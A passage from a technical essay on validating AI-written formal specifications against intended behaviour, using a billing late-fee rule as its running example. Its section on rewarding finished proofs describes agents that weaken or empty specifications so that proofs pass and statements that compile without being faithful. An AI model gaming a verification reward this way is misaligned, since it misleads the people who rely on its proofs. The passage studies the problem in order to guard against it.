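Suppose the billing team chooses six accounts. In the first three, an ordinary customer is 45 days late and owes 1,000.00, 101.99 or 2,000.00. The fourth is a type G account and the fifth is 29 days late, and both owe 1,000.00. The manual and the code agree on these five. The sixth is the ordinary account that owes 1,000.00 and is exactly 30 days late. Each account has two wrong outputs, one cent above and one cent below the right one, for a total of 12.

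| Specification | Inputs covered | Manual's answers: accepted | Manual's answers: wrong ones rejected | Old program's answers: accepted | Old program's answers: wrong ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee between 0.00 and 25.00 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 12 |
| Impossible precondition | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Copied from the code, but excluding day 30 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 12 |
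| Copied from the code | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Written from the manual | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 |

If the expected answers come from the old program, the copied specification gets a perfect score and the one written from the manual appears to have an error. If they come from the manual, the results are reversed. An agent that used the old program's answers as feedback would be pushed toward the rule that day 30 is free.

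Generating plausible wrong outputs doesn't solve this problem. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model to propose them, such as values that are off by one, and counts an output as wrong if it differs from what the program returns. A fee of 15.00 on day 30 therefore counts as wrong, and a specification earns credit for rejecting it.

This kind of filtering can discard a lot of intent. *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a study of hardware designs, reports that only 71 of 167 AI-written assertions qualified after a formal check against the reference design, which removed 86 as false positives. Most of these false positives, in three of the designs, correctly expressed a documented requirement that the reference design didn't implement.

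The old program can still supply useful inputs, and its outputs are a reasonable first draft of the answers. But someone should approve each answer based on a document or their own knowledge of the rule, and the team should record that source next to the answer. Disputed answers, such as the fee on day 30, should stay out of both rates until someone with authority decides them.

### Running mutants

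A tool can also change the program instead of the outputs, creating mutants, which are copies with one small change each. If a mutant behaves differently from the original but still satisfies the specification, the specification is weak. A verifier can test this for every input. Running each mutant on the example accounts and comparing its fees with the specification takes less work.

| Mutant of the late-fee routine | Account that reveals the change | Original fee | Mutant's fee |
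|---|---|---|---|
| "More than 30 days" becomes "30 days or more" | Ordinary, 1,000.00 at 30 days | 0.00 | 15.00 |
| The rate becomes 1.6% | Ordinary, 1,000.00 at 45 days | 15.00 | 16.00 |
| No cap | Ordinary, 2,000.00 at 45 days | 25.00 | 30.00 |
| No exemption for type G | Type G, 1,000.00 at 45 days | 0.00 | 15.00 |

The specification "for a balance of zero or more, the fee lies between 0 and 25.00" rejects only the mutant without a cap, so its mutation score is 1 of 4. The three surviving mutants show that it leaves the starting day, the rate and the exemption open. The specification copied from the code rejects all four mutants.

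But the first mutant is the program the manual calls for, so if the manual is right, the copied specification gets a point for rejecting the correct program. The specification written from the manual accepts that mutant and rejects the other three, so it scores 3 of 4. The copied specification that excludes day 30 gets the same score, although it is much worse. A mutation score therefore measures how strong a specification is, but not how faithful it is to the intended behavior.

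In a collection of hand-labeled specifications, Silva and colleagues found one that permitted exactly one output for every input, but that output didn't match the task description.

Mutants are very good at exposing weak specifications. Silva and colleagues certified a specification as weak only if a mutant passed the verifier and they had an input on which the mutant and the original program gave different results. By this test, 3,323 of 3,910 specifications from two public collections were weak. In one collection, which used labels assigned by a language model, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled strong in single-method files (70.2%) were weak.

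One simple kind of mutant replaces the entire routine with instructions that return default values. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, such mutants were enough to expose 69%, although they made up only 0.6% of all the mutants generated. A late-fee routine that always returns 0.00 would likewise satisfy "between 0 and 25.00". A team short of time could start with these mutants.

The main difficulty is mutants that behave exactly like the original. If "fee > 25.00" becomes "fee ≥ 25.00" in the late-fee code, a fee of exactly 25.00 still comes out as 25.00, so no correct specification could reject the mutant. *MutDafny* (2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, and the specifications rejected 82% of them on average. Of 284 survivors examined by hand, 77 revealed weaknesses in the specifications, 50 were unclear, and 157, more than half, were equivalent to the original, so reviewing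 them could not improve the specifications.

Filtering out equivalent mutants can also remove important ones. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* kept only mutants that passed at least one test and failed at least one, because a mutant that passes every test is probably equivalent. The company's tests use accounts at 10, 45 and 90 days, so the mutant that starts the fee on day 30 would pass them all, and the filter would discard it.

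A failed proof about a mutant doesn't always mean that the specification rejects the mutant. Misu and colleagues examined the mutants that FormalBench counted as detected for 55 specifications and found that only 27% violated the postcondition. For the rest, the verifier timed out or failed for another reason.

Vacuity checks and mutants work in similar ways. According to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), the computer scientist Orna Kupferman pointed out that vacuity and coverage checks both repeat the verification on a changed input. It takes less work to examine which parts of the program and specification a successful proof used. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) describes how this can reveal contradictory assumptions, redundant rules and code that no rule constrains, but the method requires a finished proof.

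### Comparing with real runs, one step at a time

Many programs change stored data or exchange messages over a long period, so a list of inputs and outputs doesn't capture what they do. The SysMoBench team, whose scores for model-written specifications appeared earlier, compares such programs with their specifications step by step. As SIGOPS explains, the team records real runs and cuts them into transition windows. Each window consists of

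(state before, action, state after).

A model checker checks whether, in each window, the specification allows the action to lead from the first state to the second. This gives a pass rate for each action. Because the windows are checked separately, one wrong rule early in a run doesn't prevent the team from checking the rest.

Windows would expose both errors in Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper. Suppose server 2 has voted for A and now votes for B.

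| | Votes recorded from server 2 |
|---|---|
| Before the message | A |
| After the message, in ZooKeeper | B |
| After the message, in the specification | A and B |

The specification can't reach the state that ZooKeeper reached, so the window fails. A window with a message from a later round fails too, because the specification blocks the message. In both cases, the reviewer knows which action to look at.

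For the monthly billing job, a window could contain an account before the job, the fee charge, and the account afterward. If the job also marks the account to prevent a second charge, but the specification requires everything except the fee to stay the same, checking the specification against the window will show that it omits the mark.

As with the TCP/IP traces, a specification that allows too much can pass every window. The team can reduce this problem by altering the final states and counting how many of the altered states the specification rejects.

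### Running the specification on random inputs

If a computer can evaluate the specification directly, the team can generate inputs, run the program on each one and check the result automatically. This covers many more cases than people could approve by hand.

The range of random inputs can determine what the test finds. Suppose the team compares the code with a specification written from the manual, using 10,000 random accounts. If days late are drawn uniformly from 0 to 365, about 27 accounts will be exactly 30 days late, and the conflict will almost certainly appear. If the range is a million days, the chance of including day 30 is about 1%. The team should therefore add boundary values, such as 29, 30 and 31 days, and balances of 1,666.66 and 1,666.67 for the cap.

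Strict preconditions are another obstacle, because most random inputs may violate them. For Silva and colleagues' 3,910 methods, the generator found at least one valid input for 87.8% when it used unguided random inputs, and for 96.4% when it used the precondition to construct inputs, for example by sorting a list that had to be in order.

Shashank took test inputs from the thresholds in the request and ran each program on up to 3.6 million calls. A prover later checked the 1,535 requirements that had passed these tests. It confirmed 1,517 for all inputs and found 7 to be false. It could check the other 11 only up to a limited number of calls, and 4 of those fail on longer sequences. In one of the 7 false cases, a deliberately faulty program for masking card numbers accepted a number that began with a carriage return, but none of the 131,613 test strings began with one.

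At least 11 of the 1,535 passes were therefore wrong. That is still a good result, and testing can filter out most bad combinations before anyone attempts a proof. But a specification copied from the code will agree with the code on day 30 no matter how many inputs the team tests.

### Writing separate specifications from documents and code

The best way to expose a copied bug is to compare specifications drawn from different sources. Rashid and Malik (2026), in *LLM2Alloy*, tested this on two open-source Python libraries, Flipper and Cerberus. They had GPT-4o write a specification from each library's README in Alloy, a formal language based on sets and relations. In a separate session, GPT-4o wrote another specification from the source code. It then turned each specification into tests, which the researchers ran on the library. They repeated every step three times and corrected nothing by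 hand.

Flipper manages feature flags, which let developers turn parts of a program on and off. According to its README, each flag has a unique name, but the routine that creates flags doesn't check whether a name is already in use. In the Alloy specification from the README, unique names were a condition to check, while in the one from the code they were a fact to assume.

| Source of the tests | Average number of tests | Found the duplicate-name bug |
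|---|---|---|
| Specification from the README | 8.0 | Yes, in all three runs |
| Specification from the code | 6.7 | No |
| README directly, without a specification | 37 | No |

The 37 tests written directly from the README covered 68% of the program's branches, but none tried to create the same flag twice. Branch coverage couldn't reveal this gap because the program has no code that checks for duplicate flags.

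The code-based specification didn't describe the code correctly. Flipper allows duplicate names, but the specification treated them as impossible, and this assumption hid the bug. A team should therefore compare the facts and preconditions in two specifications as carefully as their requirements.

For Cerberus, which checks data against rules, the specification from the code was more useful. It covered minimum lengths for lists as well as text, which led to two additional tests. All 34 Cerberus tests passed. The study covers only two libraries and one older model, and the researchers had not yet reported the Flipper bug to its developers. It still clearly shows why a team should keep both specifications.

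Comparing two independent readings of the same document can also expose errors. In Shashank's study of four hardware designs, two AI agents wrote formal versions of the requirements without seeing each other's work or the design. All 45 disagreements between them revealed a real error in at least one version. Agreement was less reliable, since both agents were wrong on 2 of the 11 requirements they agreed on.

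The same thing happened with a program for gift cards. The request capped the balance at $500 and offered a $5 bonus on loads of $100 or more, but didn't make clear whether the bonus counted toward the cap. Both agents and the three models that wrote the code assumed it did. Shashank's system approved three programs that violated the literal rule. Adding a third agent, told to adopt the other interpretation, removed these false approvals, but across all ten tasks it also held back 12 of the 87 correct programs.

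### Rebuilding the program from its specification

The most resource-intensive check is to hide the original code, have a model rebuild the program from the specification alone, and compare the two programs. If the specification omits a rule, the new program may behave differently.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, did this for three Python projects. A language model wrote a structured English description of each function and class, including its inputs, outputs, errors and effects on stored data. The model then rebuilt the project from these descriptions. The researchers measured the result with a score they call fidelity:

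fidelity = tests that both programs pass / tests that the original passes.

If some tests failed, the model could repair the code and the descriptions in two further rounds.

| Project | Lines of code | First attempt | After one repair round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 9,502 | 84.9% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Seaborn | 29,224 | 83.5% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Pytest | 37,770 | 0% | 91.24% | 96.80% |

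The first score is the best measure of what the original descriptions contained, because later rounds add information from failed tests. The 0% for Pytest is misleading, though, because a few errors in how the parts fit together caused nearly every test to fail. All three projects are also popular, so the model may have filled some gaps from memory, which it couldn't do for a private billing system.

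Rebuilding also depends on the tests. Suppose the late-fee specification omits the rule about dropping fractions of a cent, and the new program rounds to the nearest cent. It would charge 1.53 instead of 1.52 on a balance of 101.99. The fidelity score would still be 100%, because the company's tests use only balances that give fees in whole cents. A program rebuilt from the manual would also score 100%, because no test uses day 30.

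A team could get more from this check by having two separate sessions rebuild the program and comparing the results. If both programs satisfy the specification but return different fees, the specification is weak, just as it is when a mutant survives. But the comparison would miss a gap if both sessions filled it with the same guess. In nine of Shashank's ten programming tasks, three models made the same choice where the request contradicted itself.

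### Combining the checks

Some of these checks detect the same faults, so a team doesn't need all of them for every routine. The table compares the checks on three of the late-fee specifications, assuming the manual is right.

| Check | Fee between 0.00 and 25.00 | Copied from the code, but excluding day 30 | Copied from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Misses it | Finds it with real accounts | Misses it |
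| Approved examples | Finds it | Finds it if an example uses day 30 | Finds it if an example uses day 30 and its answer comes from outside the code |
| Mutants | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Transition windows or random inputs | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Separate specification from documents | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if the documents cover day 30 |
| Rebuilding | Probably finds it | May find it | Misses it |

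The most effective pair of checks is mutants and a separate specification written from the documents. Mutants show where a specification is incomplete, and the comparison with the documents shows where it may be wrong. The precondition check takes so little effort that the team should always add it. When two specifications conflict, approved examples at each boundary help determine which is wrong. Transition windows are worth the additional effort for programs that keep complicated state, and rebuilding is most useful for finding omissions in the description of a large system.

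Shashank's hardware study provides some evidence about how strict the comparison should be. It included 244 cases in which a faulty design violated a requirement. The table shows how many of these violations each rule would have approved. The last column shows how many of the 104 formal readings each rule accepted for the reference designs without human review.

| Rule for approving a requirement | Violations approved (of 244) | Readings accepted (of 104) |
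|---|---|---|
| The design satisfies one agent's reading | 56 | 92 |
| The design satisfies both agents' readings | 10 | 77 |
| It satisfies both, and they agree given some of the other requirements | 5 | 64 |
| It satisfies both, and they agree given all the other requirements | 0 | 31 |

Adding a second reading eliminated most of the false approvals, and requiring the readings to agree eliminated the rest. But people then had to review about 70% of the readings for the reference designs. A company might accept the second rule and its occasional errors for a late fee of at most 25.00, but the full comparison would be easier to justify for a medical device.

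Shashank lists eight ways in which a proof can wrongly approve a requirement and gives an automatic check for seven of them. The eighth is a formal rule that doesn't mean what the requesters intended. Comparing readings can expose such a rule only if at least one reader interprets the request differently. If the manual had been lost, every specification of the late fee would come from the code, and all the checks could pass with day 30 still wrong.

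## Settling doubtful behavior with people

The billing team's manual includes a charge for day 30, but the code doesn't apply it, and no document explains the difference. More searching may not help, because people may have disagreed about the rule, forgotten it, or never considered the case. If the team asks the head of billing, that person may decide the rule on the spot instead of remembering it. The team needs to know which happened, because a decision made today is no evidence about whether past bills were right.

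Even authors can forget what they meant. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the research company Galois, describes using Claude to formalize a paper he co-wrote in 2009. He had forgotten almost all of the details, but he could reread the paper.

### Two views of what there is to recover

Lahiri is optimistic about getting answers from people. In March 2026 he proposed intent formalization, in which a model turns a person's informal wishes into statements a computer can check, and the person confirms them. Only the user can judge whether a specification is right, so each question to the user should settle as much as possible. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping both, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Someone who can't read a formula can still choose between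 these two results.

The statements don't have to form a full specification. A project can start with a few tests where a misunderstanding is likely, and move on to a verifier if the program is important enough. Lahiri acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained functions. Finding good questions by generating many candidate programs also takes a lot of computation for large systems.

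Dodds doubts that most systems have a full specification to recover. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), he argues that outside a few areas, "no precise and coherent specification can be written." Exceptions include compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels, which have clear boundaries and an agreed purpose. Elsewhere he finds too many partial specifications that contradict each other. When he tells clients that their system doesn't match their documents, they may reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed the rule six months ago. When he asks whether a specification should allow some behavior, they may never have thought about it, and he then has to explain that allowing it would also mean allowing something else.

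His main example is PDF, which is hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and a huge supply of files. Users blame the reader program when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection, most files are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois worked on a formal specification with the PDF Association for several years, but the result didn't match what real readers do or settle what they should do.

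Dodds doesn't doubt the models' technical ability. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* reports that OpenAI's o3 wrote successful memory-safety annotations for 28 of 31 C functions on its first attempt, a task that requires little knowledge of what the code was meant to do. Dodds expects proofs to become easy to produce too, but adds, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

Dodds and Lahiri agree on a lot. Dodds accepts that most systems have a core that obeys some formal specification, and he recommends test cases as partial specifications that are useful immediately. Lahiri also starts with test cases. The harder disagreement is about how well this approach scales. If a system has 40 doubtful points with two options each, there are about a trillion combinations, but 40 questions are enough if the points are independent. If they aren't, the answer to one question may change the right answer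 to another, and people have to keep the whole system in mind, which is easy for the late fee and very hard for a web browser.

### Whether people can judge a formal statement

The obvious way to involve people is to show them the specification and ask whether it is right. The evidence on this is discouraging.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people could judge specifications written in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when. The 62 participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. Software reviewers have a similar job, because a specification is safe only if everything it permits is acceptable.

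Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized valid specifications but misjudged most of those that allowed the blue team to lose. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

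In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues required some participants to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". The 55 participants averaged 65%, but the higher score may not be an improvement, because they chose between two answers instead of three. The groups that drew paths scored 66% and 67%, and the group that didn't scored 62%. The difference was not significant, and drawing the paths roughly doubled the time. People who wrongly approved a specification had often drawn correct winning paths but missed the losing one. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software show people the edge cases, and testing whether lawyers and compliance officers, who have practice in finding such cases, do better.

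Programmers had similar trouble with ordinary Python. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers whether model-written postconditions correctly described short functions. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. English explanations didn't help overall, and explanations that left out part of the condition made the programmers more confident but not more accurate.

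One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return a single 1, but the faulty postcondition required two 1s. Only 10% of the participants who judged this postcondition recognized that it was wrong. Most of the others would probably have noticed the error if they had seen those two lists. Lahiri describes a specification for the same task that experts had labeled strong, even though a routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

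Kaufman and colleagues told participants to assume that the code was correct, but a reviewer at the billing company can't assume that. User ratings can't replace such tests. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students gave a tool's specifications good ratings for capturing the programs' purpose, but this doesn't show that the students would have noticed a faulty specification.

### Asking about examples instead

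People do better with concrete cases. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, an early system that Lahiri's proposal builds on.

1. A model writes several candidate programs and tests from an English description.
2. TiCoder runs every candidate on every test.
3. It picks the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates in half and asks the user whether the expected result is right.
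4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test.

If a candidates pass a test and b fail it, the test's score is

min(a, b) / max(a, b).

A score of 1 means the candidates split evenly, so either answer eliminates half of them. A score of 0 means they all agree, so the question is useless.

In a study with 15 participants, each had to find the one correct program among five. They succeeded in 40% of the tasks without help and in 84% when they first approved or rejected two tests. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, they succeeded in 64%, which was not significantly better than without help. These figures are rough because the study had few participants and only three short tasks.

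People's answers depended on how the question was asked. One test asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. Since people tend to approve what they see, offering both values and having them choose is safer. *Choose, Don't Label*, by Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, also uses multiple-choice questions, because people often make mistakes when they label examples one at a time.

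Prasad, Austen and colleagues apply this idea to formal statements. Their tool, PICK, generates several formal versions of a request, finds concrete scenarios where they differ and has the user rate those scenarios. This worked significantly better than showing users the formal versions, and it helped reveal when none of the versions was right. Prasad and colleagues also warn that too many questions, even simple ones, exhaust users and lead to errors.

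Examples can't settle everything. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) studies how much a finite set of examples can reveal about rules in linear temporal logic, another notation for behavior over time. Suppose the rule is that a reminder eventually goes out. Any finite set of examples that fits this rule also fits "a reminder goes out within n days" if n is large enough. Adding an example with a later reminder may rule out that n, but a larger one will still fit.

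A correct answer can also get lost when a model turns it into a formula. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked questions about 189 programming tasks before a model wrote the specifications in Lean. A second Sonnet session answered as the developer, with access to the correct specification, so its answers were probably better than a real developer's. In the best setup, GPT-5.6 wrote the specifications, and the share that was correct rose from 59.3% to 65.6%, though that gain could be due to chance. When Sonnet wrote them, the number of correct specifications fell by 5 with up to three questions per task and by 8 with up to ten. The largest losses were in the postconditions. None of the four setups did better overall with a limit of ten questions than with three.

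### Four questions about the late fee

The evidence record for the late fee has gaps or conflicts on four points. Each point has two options, so there are 16 candidate specifications.

| Doubtful point | Account in the question | Possible fees |
|---|---|---|
| Is day 30 free? | Ordinary, owes 1,000.00, 30 days late | 0.00 or 15.00 |
| Does the company cut fractions of a cent or round them? | Ordinary, owes 1,000.50, 45 days late | 15.00 or 15.01 |
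| Can a fee be negative? | Ordinary, balance of −200.00, 45 days late | −3.00 or 0.00 |
| Does type G exempt everyone listed under it, or only government offices? | The garden center listed under type G, owes 1,000.00, 45 days late | 0.00 or 15.00 |

The code returns the fee listed first in each row. For the second account, 1.5% of 1,000.50 is 15.0075. Truncating to the cent gives 15.00, and rounding to the nearest cent gives 15.01.

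The fee on each account depends on only one of the doubtful points. For example, a balance of 1,000.00 gives a fee in whole cents, so the rounding rule can't affect the answer about day 30. Each question therefore has a TiCoder score of 1, and the answers reduce the candidates from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. An account with 1,000.00 at 45 days would score 0, because all 16 candidates charge it 15.00. The company's existing tests use accounts like this one.

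It is worth asking about the day and the cent in separate questions. A single question about 1,000.50 at exactly 30 days could cover both, since the fee could be 0.00, 15.00 or 15.01, but someone who answers 15.00 may be thinking only about the day and ignoring the cent.

A wrong answer eliminates the right specification, and later questions won't restore it. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A second person who answers separately can expose many of the mistakes, unless both people learned the rule from the same billing screen.

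The right answer may also be missing from the table. The head of billing might say that the monthly job should never send a negative balance to the routine. The team would then add a precondition and check that the job satisfies it. If the garden center should pay 15.00, the company could correct the customer's type and leave the routine unchanged.

### Who may answer, and how to record it

Some people know what happened and others have the authority to choose a rule, so the team should treat their answers differently. The clerk can describe what callers heard about day 30 but can't decide what the company charges. The head of billing can decide that, as far as laws and contracts allow. A programmer or a language model can prepare the question but shouldn't choose the answer.

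1. Start from the evidence record, which already names who can decide each point.
2. Ask the people who remember the rule first, separately, and ask how they know it.
3. Show the person with authority the example and both fees, without revealing which one the code charges. Also offer "neither", "this should never happen" and "I don't know".
4. Then explain what the code does, what the evidence says and how many accounts the rule affects, and let the person reconsider.
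5. Include an example with a fee that is certainly wrong, such as 30.00 when the cap is 25.00. If the person approves it, the other approvals are worth little.
6. Save each answer as a test, and check the finished specification against all of them.

The fifth step resembles a planned control in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026), where readers will receive a specification with one deliberately wrong clause to catch those who answer from memory. The last step protects against the losses Allaham and colleagues found.

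The record should distinguish a decision from a recollection. For example, the head of billing may choose to charge for day 30 without knowing why a programmer changed the code in 2011.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Example | Ordinary account, owes 1,000.00, 30 days late |
| Answer | 15.00 |
| Kind of answer | New decision, not a recollection |
| Who decided | The head of billing, with the date and reason |
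| Applies to | Bills from January 1 onward |
| Still unknown | Whether the company granted an extra day in 2011 |
| Effect on the code | It fails the new rule and needs a change |

Without the third and fifth fields, a later reader might conclude that the company had undercharged customers since 2011. Notes without a source can mislead models too. While formalizing the old paper, Dodds found that Claude occasionally got a concept wrong, wrote the error into a comment and later relied on that comment.

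The example should stay with the rule whenever someone passes the rule on. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes a list of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs about one of Amazon's cryptographic libraries meant. Even so, caveats tend to disappear as each person explains the results to someone less technical. "A customer who owes 1,000.00 pays 15.00 on day 30" is harder to distort than a condition about when a grace period ends.

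### When nobody knows

If nobody remembers the rule, the team can first work out how much money depends on it. Of the 10,000 calls it recorded earlier, 130 were for accounts at exactly 30 days. With a cap of 25.00 each, at most 3,250.00 is in dispute. The head of billing may be willing to choose a rule for that amount without a long investigation. The team can also accept "It doesn't matter" as an answer if it comes from someone with the authority to give it.

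If nobody will decide, the specification can deliberately leave the point open. For an ordinary account at 30 days, the postcondition would be

fee = 0.00 or fee = the normal charge.

This specification is weak, but it accurately reflects the doubt about day 30. It still rejects a fee of 7.00 on the 1,000.00 account, and a proof can cover every other day in full. A precondition that excludes day 30 would remove the check on that day's fee, so it makes sense only if the program sends day-30 accounts to a person.

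The company still has to bill the customer who will be 30 days late tomorrow, so the program must produce one answer even if the specification allows two. Until someone decides, keeping the present fee of 0.00 is sensible, because starting to charge later is easier than finding and refunding everyone the company has overcharged. The team should record this as a temporary choice, with a named reviewer and a review date.

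## How a wrong specification turns into false assurance

Suppose the billing team had never compared the manual with the code, and had taken its late-fee rule from a language model that read only the code. The rule "day 30 is free" could then spread through the company in four steps, each looking reasonable to the person taking it.

1. The model copies the rule from the code, the proof succeeds, and an engineer reports that the routine meets its specification.
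2. A manager shortens this to "the late-fee routine is verified".
3. A second team verifies the monthly job, and its proof inherits the free day from the routine's postcondition.
4. The company rewrites the system. A programmer follows the manual and charges for day 30, the proof fails, and the programmer changes the new code to match the specification.

The engineer's report is true, but the manager's version leaves out the specification, so most readers will take it to mean the bills are right. By the time of the rewrite, the rule has more authority than it had as one line of old code, although nobody has learned anything about what the company wanted.

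Companies that sell verification sometimes also treat proof that a system meets its specification as proof that it does what was intended. Galois promises proofs that critical components "behave exactly as intended" and calls the process "the last patch you need", although its own scientist Mike Dodds doubts that most systems have a full specification. Its examples, such as memory isolation and access control, have a clearer purpose than a billing rule, but the promise still holds only if somebody stated the intention correctly.

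A copied bug is one of five ways in which a valid proof can mislead people.

| What is wrong | Late-fee example | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The specification repeats a bug | No fee on day 30 | Whether anyone wanted day 30 to be free |
| It allows too much | A fee between 0.00 and 25.00 | The starting day, the rate and the exemption |
| Nothing can violate it | A rule for accounts both 0 and more than 30 days late | Everything |
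| It omits an assumption about the environment | Clerks give type G only to customers who should be exempt | Whether the clerks do so |
| It describes a model that differs from the code | The model allows negative balances, but the program's data field has no sign | What the program does when a customer has overpaid |

The published failures below include all of these except the copied bug. Copied bugs may not be rare, but when the code, the specification and the proof all agree, an outside reviewer needs separate evidence of intent to find one.

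### Rewarding a finished proof

The way people train and instruct AI systems makes some of these errors more likely. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. If the code has a bug, the agent can succeed only with an unfaithful specification, as in the repair loop described earlier.

In *SpecRL*, a model learns from rewards for the specifications it writes, and an empty specification that passes can outscore a meaningful one that fails. To prevent this, the system gives no reward for specifications that require nothing or that no input can satisfy, or when the model adds unproved assumptions or changes the program. These rules exclude the most obvious ways to game the reward, but they don't exclude a specification such as "no fee up to and including day 30".

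*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* includes a benchmark in which models repair proofs without changing the trusted specification, so they can't make a proof succeed by altering what it has to prove. But the owner of a legacy system usually doesn't have a trusted specification to start from.

A model can also change a statement's meaning when no reward is at stake. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test on graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. A team that judged the agent by how many statements compiled would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

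### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

People made similar mistakes before AI wrote proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols that coordinate the servers and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

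| Location | Bugs | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A faulty program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could let a faulty program pass, and one prevented verification |
| Code connecting the verified part to clients, the network and the disk | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang, and several caused wrong results |

IronFleet's specification didn't require its server to handle duplicate requests correctly, although the server did. For example, if the network delivers the request "add 1 to the counter" twice, the server should add 1 only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, in effect making a mutant by hand, and the altered server still passed verification.

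IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They already knew about it and understood linearizability, the guarantee they had proved, as not covering repeated requests. They added a comment to the code clarifying this. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect this protection, and that two readings of the same guarantee are enough to cause errors. Both sides have a point, but a programmer who saw only the word "linearizability" would have had no warning of the gap.

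Chapar contained a check that could never fail. In the example program, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The check ran only when the post contained "Uploaded", but it then tested whether the post was empty instead of whether the photo was missing. The developers corrected it.

Most of the other bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's method assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. As with Ariane 5, the system could fail even when the proved part worked correctly.

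One of Verdi's crashes occurred in code generated from the verified part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a routine that listed the missing entries ran out of memory for its nested calls. The proof established that the routine gave the right answer, but didn't cover its memory use.

The three systems were prototypes, and they are too few to give a reliable error rate. The results are still encouraging for verification, because protocols of this kind are hard to get right and mature unverified systems often contain protocol bugs. The connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long, so it is practical to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these weak points that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. At the billing company, the equivalent would be testing the code that reads balances from the ledger and passes them to the late-fee routine.

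### A verified compression program

The verified zlib implementation mentioned earlier follows the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote the program, called lean-zip, and proved theorems about it in Lean. As kirancodes.me reports, one of the main theorems covers all data smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

This guarantee is useful, but it covers only files that the program itself compressed. An attacker's file may never have gone through "compress". The theorem would also be true of two functions that returned their input unchanged, so other theorems have to show that the program uses the right format.

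A Claude agent tested the program with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a serious one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but it calculates the sum with a 64-bit number that starts again from 0 after 2^64 − 1. A 156-byte ZIP file can give n as 2^64 − 1. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them.

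The other bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. This part used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program request more memory than the computer had. A fix for the runtime was awaiting approval when the author updated the article.

Even the checker can be wrong. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) shows an accepted proof that 0 = 1, which exploited a flaw in Lean. Lean's developers had fixed the flaw within a day of its identification.

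### When the proof describes another program

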